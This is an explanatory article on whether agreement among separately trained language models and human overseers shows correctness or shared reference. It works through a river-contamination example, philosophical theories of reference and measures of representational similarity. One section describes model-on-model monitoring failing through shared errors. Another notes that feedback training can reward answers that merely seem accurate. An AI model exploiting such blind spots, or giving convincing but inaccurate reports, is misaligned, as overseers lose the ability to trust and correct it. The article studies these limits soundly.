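# Shared reference and agreement between separately trained language models and human overseers

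## What it means for models and people to agree

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage will continue. Models trained separately by different companies tend to give the same answer to a factual question, whether or not that answer is correct. Human overseers, the people who judge, correct or approve what an AI system says, often take this agreement as a sign that the answer is correct. Long before language models existed, philosophers asked how far agreement among speakers determines what their words mean, and whether it has any bearing on what is true. These questions now matter in practice, because when two models and a person all accept a sentence, they may be right, share a mistake, or mean different things by it.

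### Three river samples

Suppose a laboratory draws water from three spots on a river over several weeks and writes a report on each. The reports give the average count of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that points to sewage or animal waste, in colony-forming units (cfu) per 100 millilitres. The count is 300 for sample 1, 110 for sample 2 and 20 for sample 3. Two language models from different companies, model A and model B, process the reports, and a human inspector reads them. All three conclude, "Sample 1 is contaminated."

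Whether that statement is correct depends partly on the water and partly on what "contaminated" means. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends limits for water that people swim in, including rivers. Its *Recreational Water Quality Criteria* (2012) contain two sets of limits, corresponding to two rates of illness among swimmers, and EPA holds that either set gives enough protection. EPA's factsheet *E. coli* gives the limit for the average as 126 cfu in one set and 100 cfu in the other. Sample 1 is over both limits and sample 3 is under both. Sample 2 is between them, so measuring the water further would not settle whether it is contaminated. Someone has to choose a limit. In the United States the states do this, and EPA's limits have no regulatory force until a state adopts them.

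American drinking-water law uses the closely related word "contaminant" far more broadly. EPA's *Types of Drinking Water Contaminants* explains that the legal term covers anything in water other than water molecules. According to EPA's *Definition of "Contaminant"*, the presence of contaminants does not necessarily mean there is a health risk. By the legal definition, tap water and all three samples contain contaminants.

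### Meaning, truth and two questions about agreement

What a sentence means is different from whether it is true. To understand "sample 1 is contaminated" is to know, at least roughly, what would make it true, such as an average count above 126 in that water. Someone can understand the sentence without knowing whether the count is that high.

Agreement helps determine what "contaminated" means. If a state's laboratories and inspectors settle on a threshold of 126, then "contaminated" means "over 126" in their reports because they agreed on it. Had they settled on 100, sample 2 would have counted as contaminated with the same number of bacteria in it. But their agreement doesn't determine how many bacteria a sample contains. If the laboratory swapped the labels on bottles 1 and 3, the two models and the inspector would all rely on the same mislabelled report and wrongly agree that sample 1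 is contaminated.

The distinction is less clear when people use "contaminated" to mean "unsafe to swim in". A limit is then a hypothesis about where the danger begins, and everyone could agree on one that is too high. The EPA bases its limits on studies that link bacteria counts to illness in swimmers. Those studies leave some room to choose between 100 and 126, but they rule out a limit of 50,000.

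So there are two questions to ask about any agreement. The constitutive question is whether the agreement makes the description correct: if the parties had agreed on something else, with the rest of the world unchanged, would something else have been correct? The evidential question is whether the agreement is a sign that the description is correct. This one has a standard form in probability. Write *A* for the event that all the parties accept a claim and *C* for the event that the claim is true. Their agreement is evidence for the claim when

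P(*A* | *C*) > P(*A* | not *C*),

that is, when they are likelier to accept it together if it is true than if it is false. The larger the ratio between the two probabilities, the stronger the evidence. For "the limit in this state is 126", the answer to the constitutive question is yes. For "the count in sample 1 is over 126", it is no, and the evidential question is the one that matters. Its answer depends on how the parties came to agree, which for the models means how companies trained them.

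### How a language model gets its answers

Training begins with an enormous amount of text, which a program cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually followed more probable. After this pretraining on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text fluently. The procedure never checks sentences against the things they describe. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that large collections of text contain many factual errors, which a model at this stage may repeat, though later training removes some common misconceptions.

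The company then trains the model further to behave as an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the first model until its answers score well by those predictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes workers, hired through outside data platforms, who select preferred answers and test the model for safety. Human approval has therefore shaped a model's answers before any overseer reads them. An overseer may find a model's report convincing partly because training favoured convincing reports.

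A language model represents every token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. Each layer recomputes these vectors using the surrounding text, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". To get a single vector for a whole sentence, researchers often average the token vectors in the last layer and scale the result to length 1. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) does this, then checks whether sentences that people rate as similar also have similar vectors. One way to measure the similarity of two such vectors is to multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. A result of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

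| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 is contaminated. | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| The first sample is polluted. | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| The train is late. | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

In both models, the two sentences about the river have a similarity of 0.96, and "Sample 1 is contaminated" has a similarity of 0 with the sentence about the train. Yet no sentence has the same vector in both models, and the vector (0.6, 0.8) represents the contaminated sample in model A but the late train in model B. A single vector therefore can't be compared directly across models, but the models can share the same pattern of similarities between sentences.

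### What separate training leaves in common

"Separately trained" means that different companies ran the training, each adjusting its own set of weights, though their training material may overlap. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from the company's own crawler, data that vendors and experienced professionals wrote for training, and text from older GPT models and unnamed third-party models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl, along with pages from the company's own crawler, human preference data and the output of unnamed language models.

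The exact overlap is unknown. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reviewed the summaries that European law now requires. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers say they used Common Crawl but not which version. The human raters are even harder to trace. Companies that hire through outside platforms may well draw on the same pool of people, but Anthropic does not name its platforms in the system card.

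Almost all these models also use the same basic design, the transformer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that they tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. It suggests overlapping web text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons. There may be other causes, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors even when their companies and architectures differ. If a mistaken figure for safe *E. coli* levels had spread across the web, models A and B could both have learned it, and the inspector would then be getting two answers from a single source.

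### Five kinds of agreement

"The models agree with the inspector" can mean at least five different things.

| Kind of agreement | What the parties share | In the river example |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | They accept or reject the same sentence | All three accept "sample 1 is contaminated" |
| Same internal geometry | Their representations place the same inputs in the same pattern of near and far | Both models place report 2 nearer to report 3 than to report 1 |
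| Same use of a word | They apply the word in the same conditions and draw the same conclusions from it | All three would call any water over 126 contaminated and advise against swimming |
| Same referent | Their words pick out the same thing | "Sample 1" is the same water for all three |
| Same convention | Each keeps to a rule because the others do, where another rule would have served | Each applies 126, and would switch to 100 if the others did |

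Two models can give the same verdicts while using a term differently. Suppose model A applies the limit of 126 and model B the limit of 100. They agree about samples 1 and 3, so the difference stays hidden until somebody asks about sample 2. *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context* (Koch, 2025) describes two prime ministers who agree that events in a third country demand "a strong signal", though one has economic benefits in mind and the other economic sanctions. On Koch's analysis, the parties to a merely verbal agreement accept the same sentence but mean different things by it, and each assumes the other means what he does. Chalmers similarly argues in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) that whether a dispute over a sentence is merely verbal depends on what else the parties agree and disagree about, so we can't tell from the sentence alone. Koch's account relies on what speakers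 intend to convey, and language models may not intend anything. The river case doesn't require intentions, because the models only need to apply different cut-offs.

Two models can also give the same verdicts with different internal geometry, or different verdicts with similar geometry. Model A might encode the bacteria count and model B the distance to the nearest sewage outfall, yet both could give the same verdict on all three samples. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, note that models can reach identical outputs by different internal paths. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a more general version of the problem, in which two agents predict exactly the same observations but explain them by different unobserved quantities. Models could also rank the three reports in the same order but set different thresholds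 for "contaminated". *SharedSAE* (2026) offers some evidence of this. It built one dictionary of internal features for four language models, and a single description fitted all four for 88 of the 90 features examined, but the effects of those features on the models' predictions matched only moderately.

Two models can represent inputs in similar ways even when the inputs refer to nothing. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) gave pairs of models the same inputs and scored how well they matched in which inputs they placed close together and which far apart, with 1 for a perfect match. Ordinary sentences scored highest. Lists of real words scored 0.38, grammatical sentences with invented words 0.34, and lists of nonwords 0.31. Because lists of nonwords refer to nothing, the similarity between models on those lists can't be a shared referent.

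Two models can use words in the same way but refer to different things. Suppose a clerk mistakenly sends model A a report on water from the bridge and model B a report on water from the weir, both headed "sample 1". The models use every word alike and give the same verdict, but about different water. If both instead receive the bridge report, and model B misreads 300 as 30 and calls the water clean, their verdicts differ. These verdicts contradict each other only because they are about the same water. Both examples assume that the models' words refer to the water, but philosophers dispute whether they do and through what connection.

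Two models can use words in the same way as each other but differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that models and people list for abstract words. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings and inner states than people did. The best model's pattern correlated with the human one at about 0.38, against an estimated ceiling of 0.97 for people. The models resembled one another much more closely than they resembled people. Associations are only one part of a word's use, and models and people may agree more closely on "contaminated", which can be checked with a laboratory test, than on the abstract words in the study.

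A convention requires more than matching use. If both models call water over 126 contaminated because they learned that limit from the same web pages, neither uses it because the other does. If model A were retrained on a limit of 100, model B would still use 126. Inspectors in one state who use 126 so that their reports are comparable do have a convention, though they can still disagree about sample 1 if one of them misreads the count.

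### When one model checks another

Companies now use language models to grade, filter and monitor the output of other models, because human checking is slow and expensive. In this arrangement the checking model raises an alarm only when it disagrees. Gorbett and colleagues point out that the person in charge therefore sees no alarm whether both models are right or both make the same mistake. They define false agreement as both models accepting the same false claim. Across pairs drawn from 15 models, both models accepted about 13% of the false claims in their text answers. Models can also agree with one another more than with human judges. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found this when three models classified pupils' mistakes.

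People rely on such agreement, often with good results. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had experienced quiz players compete with two AI teammates each. Teams gave their own answer first and could then change it. They switched 82% of the time when both AIs offered the same correct answer, and 45% when the AIs disagreed, even if one was correct. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct first guess in more than 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall. Yet an annotator who coded video of the games found that players who went by the AIs' agreement were right every time. These two results don't fit together well, but overall, following the agreement usually helped, and the exceptions were hard to spot.

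In a quiz, agreement between AIs is evidence about the correct answer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed that evidence in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from a system that assessed photographs and technical specifications separately. The experimenters chose cases so that the system's overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments matched. Participants who could see that the assessments matched still followed the advice more. Seeing a mismatch made no difference to their decisions. Both assessments came from one system, so the experiment bears only indirectly on separate models, but studies with panels of AI advisers have had similar results. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people often revised their answers to follow a consensus, and a single dissenting adviser partly relieved the pressure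 to do so. Following the consensus also made them more accurate on some of the tasks.

Experience alone does not correct this. Across four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people came to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones (67% against 21% of the time), but only if they received outside feedback on the models' accuracy. The river inspector would need that feedback from a source other than models A and B, such as a second laboratory's count of the bacteria in sample 1.

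## What connects a model's words to things in the world

A second laboratory's count can correct models A and B only if their verdict was about the water that the laboratory tested. When the inspector says "sample 1", she can pick up the bottle to show what she means. A model that learned from text alone has had no contact with the bottle or the river. Whether its words can still be about them depends on what is required for *reference*, the relation between a word and the thing it refers to. Without an account of reference, nobody can say whether two models that accept the same sentence are using its words to refer to the same thing, to different things or to nothing.

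### The case that a model's words refer to nothing

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner can find out which characters go together, but never that one of them stands for water.

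Harnad was writing about programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. Language models compute with vectors, and training places words that occur in similar contexts near one another. This makes a vector less arbitrary than the shape of a written character, but nearness is still a relation between words. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of how a vector could be about anything beyond language. Researchers, they note, use "grounding" for a representation's connection to five different things: the thing it represents, perception and movement, other words, what a conversation partner understands, or a body of knowledge. They argue that only the first, which they call referential grounding, would solve the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts their focus on referential grounding but holds that the problem remains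 unsolved.

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict each person's replies well. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk, and when the other islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can even reply that this sounds like a great idea. Then she writes that a bear is attacking her and that she has some sticks and needs advice. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

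Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, and concluded that a system can't learn it from the form of language alone. In their thought experiment, an octopus that has learned language only by intercepting two islanders' messages can't help one of them fend off a bear. Current models do give sensible advice about bears, because their training text, unlike the islanders' messages, contains plenty of it. But the argument about meaning still stands, because the advice might help an islander who already knows what a bear is even if nothing connects the octopus's use of the word to bears.

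Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a stronger conclusion from two premises:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine Sita, who mistakes an object in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners take her to mean that, which would make her sentence true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to unambiguous words, since any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages and something has to select one. The intention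 can be implicit. A child who has never thought about linguistic conventions can have it, as long as a thought about bats leads her to say "bat".

For the second premise, they argue that training only ever rewards the prediction of tokens, and that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its vectors indicates that they encode language. In support, they say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the vector a model starts with, not of the ones that later layers compute. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) cites work on an earlier model, BERT, in which the senses of ambiguous words formed separate clusters. This doesn't refute the premise, because separating two senses of "bat" doesn't connect either of them to actual bats.

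Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from models. On their account, readers treat the output as if a competent speaker had written it, and so supply what the paper calls *ersatz meaning*. If they are right, models A and B produced matching strings that the inspector read in the same way, but the models never agreed that sample 1 is contaminated. The match could still be evidence of contamination, just as two smoke alarms going off is evidence of a fire even though neither alarm refers to fire.

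### Reference through other people

Mandelkern and Linzen base their reply on *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker. Externalists developed it in opposition to an older theory that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. In lectures published in 1980, Saul Kripke objected that people often refer to someone they are badly wrong about. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay on Kripke and language models, describes his example of a person whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. On the older theory, this person's "Einstein" would refer to the bomb's inventor, if there was one, but the person is actually referring to Einstein and has a false belief about him.

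In Kripke's alternative, someone first gives a person or thing a name. Each new speaker learns the name from someone who already uses it, and intends to use it for whatever that person used it for. A present-day use of "Einstein" therefore refers to the man whose naming began this chain of uses, whatever the speaker believes about him.

Hilary Putnam added that what a word refers to can depend on *deference* to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech and believe the same things about both. Yet if one of them calls an elm a beech, the statement is false, so that person's word "beech" refers to beeches. Putnam's explanation is partly that ordinary speakers use the word for whatever experts take it to refer to.

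Hilary Putnam's most famous case is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water". Still, the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had used it for. When chemists on Earth discovered that water is H₂O, they learned something about water and didn't change the meaning of the word.

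Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to models through the example of Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which states that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone. Now suppose a model trained on Luke's sentence repeats it. Like Luke, the model received only strings of letters, which sceptics treat as a reason to doubt that its words refer. But those strings had a history that led back to Peano, and Luke didn't need to know that history for his word to refer.

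Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way. They think the ordinary way in which models interact counts in favour of this, though they don't claim to have proved that models refer. They compare models with Izzy, an imaginary person who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language from a screen, and expect most people to accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, reports that Steffen Koch has argued more firmly that models inherit the reference of names, and of some general terms, from their training text.

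Kripke's requirement that each speaker intend to keep the reference is the obvious difficulty. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has left the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention would have to be very slight, since small children have it, and leave open whether models do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say models don't. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, tries to do without the intention by adapting an idea of the philosopher Gareth Evans. Some users of a name, the *producers*, deal directly with its bearer and add to what the community knows. The rest are *consumers*, who rely on that shared information. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name they use. This revises Evans's view, which required an intention to take part in the practice.

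*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* places the break between a model's words and the world earlier, in training. A model uses sentences about Einstein as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring what the books are about. On this view models do refer, but through the intentions of the people who designed them to produce true sentences. A thermostat's display can likewise be true without the thermostat intending anything. Part of the essay's evidence about training is ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is a poor source. The comparison with counting also overlooks the fact that training lets a model answer questions about Einstein, which counting "and"s wouldn't let anyone do.

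If deference extends to models, two models that apply different limits to the river samples, one 126 and the other 100, can still mean the same thing by "contaminated". If both use the word as the state's officials define it, and the state has adopted 126, then both refer to water over 126. The model that calls sample 2 contaminated is mistaken about the limit and isn't using a different concept.

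### When a model coins a name

Inheritance can't fully explain how a model's words refer if models can introduce names of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend a version of inheritance that requires no intentions. If a page of a Shakespeare biography falls into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They argue that words in a model's new sentences can refer in a similar way, because the model takes them from human text and reliably combines them into intelligible sentences. A program that drew words at random might also print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but only by accident, and they judge that the sentence as a whole would be meaningless.

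They then describe the *novel reference problem*. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though presumably nobody in the training text had called him that. They also propose a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which nobody could have referred to before the model drew them.

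Perhaps the reference comes from a human intention somewhere else in the process. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places and doubt each of them:

- **The people who gave feedback in training.** Models without that training could probably coin names too.
- **The builders.** Two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and one to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
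- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A random process could have produced the same prompt, and the answer would seem to refer just as well.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising option, but a reader could find the same meaning in letters that the wind had made in sand.

They take the problem as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for anyone who gives some credence to the theory that a system has these states whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well.

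A less dramatic reply is that "Marion Starlight" might borrow its reference from older words such as "Committee of Public Safety", since Kripke allowed speakers to introduce a name with a description. But the description would have to single out one person, and the details above don't quite do so, because Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. Something else has to determine which of the three the name refers to, such as the model's answers to further questions or a link inside the model to the name "Robespierre".

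Agreement also plays a larger role with coined names. If a second model reads the text and starts to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, no established usage could show that it is wrong. The two models' shared practice may then help make Robespierre the name's referent. It couldn't do that for the name "Robespierre", which already had a referent.

### Error, function and the disjunction problem

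A theory of reference also has to explain how a word or an internal state can be wrong about something. Suppose an internal state of model A becomes active when the model reads certain river reports, and leads it to write "contaminated". In 90 of 100 such cases, the water really has a count over 126. In the other 10, a typing error has turned 30 into 300. On the simplest causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it. Both high counts and typing errors cause this state, so it is about "a high count or a typing error", and the model was right all 100 times.

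The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory turns every mistake into a correct report of an "either–or". Talk of information doesn't help by itself. A state carries information about a high count if

P(high count | state active) > P(high count),

but the same state may also raise the probability of a typing error. Without a solution, there could be no false agreement either. If models A and B both read the mistyped report and both wrote "contaminated", they would both be right.

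According to *teleosemantics*, a state is about the thing it has the function of tracking. Grindrod explains this with a standard example, a frog that shoots out its tongue at a speck of dirt. The dirt caused the signal in the frog's brain, but the signal is about flies because the mechanism evolved for catching flies, so the frog has made a mistake. If two frogs snap at the same speck, they agree with each other but have both made this mistake.

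Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for a language model's internal state to be about something in the world. They restated these in a blog post, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, after a revised version of their paper of the same title appeared in 2026. The state must carry information about that thing, however indirectly. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. They think text satisfies the first condition, since the people who write it live in the world and describe it. Further training for accuracy can satisfy the second, since it preserves states that help the model give true answers. More tentatively, they suggest that training on prediction alone is sometimes enough. Models trained only to predict moves in a board game developed internal states that track the position on the board.

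On this account, whether a model's internal state is about something in the world depends on why training kept that state. A camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a model's states might track features of the world for which people have no concept. A model could then use the word "contaminated" just as people do while the states behind it were about something else.

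Grindrod objects that GPT-3 was already impressive without the relatively small final stage of training, so it would be odd if that stage made the difference between reference and its absence. This objection has lost some force since 2024 because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, the later stages have become much more central to what models can do. Grindrod's second point is harder to answer. A model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing would presumably learn to predict that language well, so success at prediction doesn't show that the model's states have the function of tracking things in the world. Grindrod prefers to start from the function of words, following Ruth Millikan. On her theory, speakers keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for them and their hearers, and a model that has learned when people use the word continues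 that history.

Fodor also worried that function may not be specific enough. The frog's ancestors would have eaten just as well if the signal had been about small dark moving things, since most of those were flies. Training on human feedback raises a similar doubt. Raters reward answers that seem accurate to them, and most of these are accurate, so the function of model A's state could be to track contaminated water or to track what people accept as contaminated water. On the second reading, the state still performs its function when the model repeats the raters' mistake. Training that checks answers against measurements rather than opinions would favour the first reading.

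### Sorting the positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate by two kinds of meaning. *Inferential* meaning concerns relations between pieces of text, such as the step from "car" to "vehicle". *Referential* meaning concerns relations between text and the world. He finds five positions in the literature:

1. Models have neither kind.
2. They have only inferential meaning.
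3. They also have reference, because their internal structure maps onto the structure of the world.
4. They also have reference, because they belong to chains of communication.
5. Only chatbots that learned from human feedback have reference.

He puts Bender and Koller in the first group, Mandelkern and Linzen in the fourth, and Coelho Mollo and Millière in the fifth. The last placement slightly oversimplifies Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, given what they say about board games.

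Søgaard defends a sixth position, that reference depends on both internal structure and outside history. He suggests that colour words get their reference mainly from structure and proper names mainly from chains. He argues against relying on chains alone by imagining two models trained on the same text from different starting weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has linked slamming with doors and the other because it has linked Benny with doors. Their connections to the outside world are the same, so a theory based only on those connections gives no grounds for saying that one model understands the sentence better. This is a good objection to a theory of understanding but less clearly to a theory of reference, since Luke can refer to Peano while understanding very little about him.

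Rhee thinks the debate relies too much on the idea of a single word "hooking onto" a single thing. He proposes that an expression has a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction through which people converge on what they are talking about. A speaker who keeps Paris, France apart from Paris, Texas, and accepts correction when the two get mixed up, shows the right profile. Models have no perceptions or memories of Paris, but Rhee argues that training turns the traces of human profiles in text into stable numerical relations. He doesn't reject causal chains, since the profile is meant to explain how a model uses the reference it inherits.

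### Same words, different liquids

The Twin Earth thought experiment can test whether agreement between models establishes shared reference. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid called "water" there is XYZ, not H₂O. Suppose a company on each planet collects a body of text, and the two texts are identical letter for letter. If both companies use the same training procedure and the same random starting weights, their models will have identical weights and give identical answers. If the causal theory extends to models, "water" refers to H₂O in Earth's model and to XYZ in Twin Earth's. Teleosemantics also implies this, because training selected the states of Earth's model for carrying information about H₂O and those of Twin Earth's for carrying information about XYZ. Comparing the models' answers or internal vectors could not reveal the difference.

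Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a related thought experiment to argue against Lederman and Mahowald. If the training text had come from speakers of "English*", which has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, the model would have learned the same weights. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns rather than to whether text is intelligible. An externalist can accept the thought experiment and say that the model's words would then have referred to different things.

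Søgaard finds it hard to accept that two identical models could differ in reference only because one had an extra step of training. He imagines a model that already performs perfectly, so further training on feedback doesn't change it. On the fifth position, the "new" model refers and its identical original doesn't, which he calls absurd. This objection doesn't apply to Twin Earth, where the two histories connect the same word to different liquids. In Søgaard's case, both copies come from the same text about the same things, so a theory based on causal chains can treat them alike, and the problem arises only for theories that make reference depend on the extra training.

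The causal theory has its own problem if an inspector from Earth questions the Twin Earth model. The model's word "water" then has a history on Twin Earth, through its training text, and on Earth, through her question. Kripke's picture of a single chain doesn't settle which history determines what the word refers to.

Conversely, speakers can agree about almost nothing and still refer to the same person. The essay on ChatGPT and names gives the example of someone who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta. This listener and an art historian would disagree about nearly every sentence containing the name. But if the listener says "They were talking about Botticelli", that is a true report about the painter. As with the misread report from the bridge, the two can contradict each other only because they are talking about the same thing.

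Mandelkern and Linzen mention that to refer to elms, a speaker may have to draw at least some of the usual inferences, such as from "elm" to "tree". That would rule out the pasta case. The table below compares the theories. In it, "agreement" means that two speakers or models accept largely the same sentences, unless otherwise noted.

| What fixes the referent | Is agreement necessary for shared reference? | Is it sufficient? |
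|---|---|---|
| The speaker's descriptions | No. Different descriptions can fit the same thing | Yes, if the descriptions fit only one thing and the words in them already share referents |
| A causal chain | No | No |
| Deference to experts | No, if both defer to the same experts | No |
| The function of an internal state | No | No |
| A match between internal structure and the world | Yes, roughly, but in structure rather than in verdicts | In principle, if the structure is rich enough to fit only one set of things |
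| A chain together with a referential profile | Some overlap in use | No |
| The speaker's intentions | No | No, and on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view models have no reference to share |

Of the accounts listed, only descriptions and structure let agreement guarantee a shared referent. The condition on descriptions raises the same question about the words inside them, and critics of the structural view reply that one structure can fit many different sets of things. On the other accounts, finding out whether two models mean the same water by "sample 1" requires tracing the label to the report each model read and the bottle that report described. Matching answers are still useful evidence. Real models learn from overlapping text about one planet, so when two of them use "water" or "Peano" alike in thousands of sentences, both uses most likely go back to the same thing. A label such as "sample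 1" gives much weaker grounds for that inference because every laboratory uses it for a different bottle.

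## How similar the internal representations of separate models are

Models A and B might give the same answers about the river because they arrange what they have learned in the same way. On the structural account of reference, such a match could help determine what their words refer to. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether separately trained models actually arrange their inputs alike. Much of the argument is about measurement, because two reasonable measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of models.

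### Two measures of similarity

Each model has its own coordinates, so vectors from two models can't be compared directly. Researchers usually give both models the same inputs, measure how the resulting vectors relate to each other within each model, and compare those relations between the models.

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* starts with a choice of how many neighbours to look at, *k*. For each input *i*, let N_A(*i*) be the *k* other inputs that lie nearest to it in model A, and N_B(*i*) the *k* nearest in model B. With *n* inputs,

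overlap = (1/*n*) Σ_i |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*.

This is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. It runs from 0 (no shared neighbours) to 1 (the same neighbours for every input).

Real vectors have many entries, but suppose each model placed five sentences along a line, so that a single number gives each position. Two sentences call sample 1 "contaminated" and "polluted", one calls sample 3 "clean", and two say that a train is "late" or "on time". Model A sorts the sentences by topic. Model B puts bad news at one end and good news at the other. With *k* = 2:

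| Sentence | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contaminated | 0 | 0 | polluted, clean | polluted, late | 1/2 |
| polluted | 1 | 2 | contaminated, clean | contaminated, late | 1/2 |
| clean | 3 | 9 | polluted, contaminated | on time, late | 0 |
| late | 8 | 5 | on time, clean | polluted, clean | 1/2 |
| on time | 10 | 12 | late, clean | clean, late | 1 |

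The average is 0.5, which is no better than chance, because each sentence has only four others to choose from and random picks would match half the time on average. In general, the overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1). With *k* = 1 the overlap in this example is 0.4, against 0.25 by chance, and with *k* = 4 it has to be 1. An overlap score therefore means little unless one knows *k* and *n*.

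*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses every pair of inputs, near or far. First subtract each model's average vector from all its vectors. Then let K_ij be the product of vectors *i* and *j* in model A (multiply entry by entry and add up), and L_ij the same product in model B. The score is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

where each sum runs over all pairs. It equals 1 when model B's products are a constant multiple of model A's. For the five sentences, CKA is 0.58, and random pairings would average 0.25. So these two models are exactly at chance in their two nearest neighbours and well above it on CKA, partly because both put "contaminated" and "on time" at opposite ends of the line.

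### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) started the current debate with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data and for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, models trained on enough of either will come to represent the world they depict.

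Their first test used 78 vision models. They gave each model 1,000 photographs of places, measured neighbour overlap at *k* = 10, and checked how many of 19 classification tasks each model could handle. The models that solved more tasks resembled one another more closely than the weaker ones did. But 49 of the 78 were versions of one small network, trained on different sets of images, some of them synthetic, and 17 were transformers. If the transformers were mostly among the strong models, part of the similarity may come from their common design.

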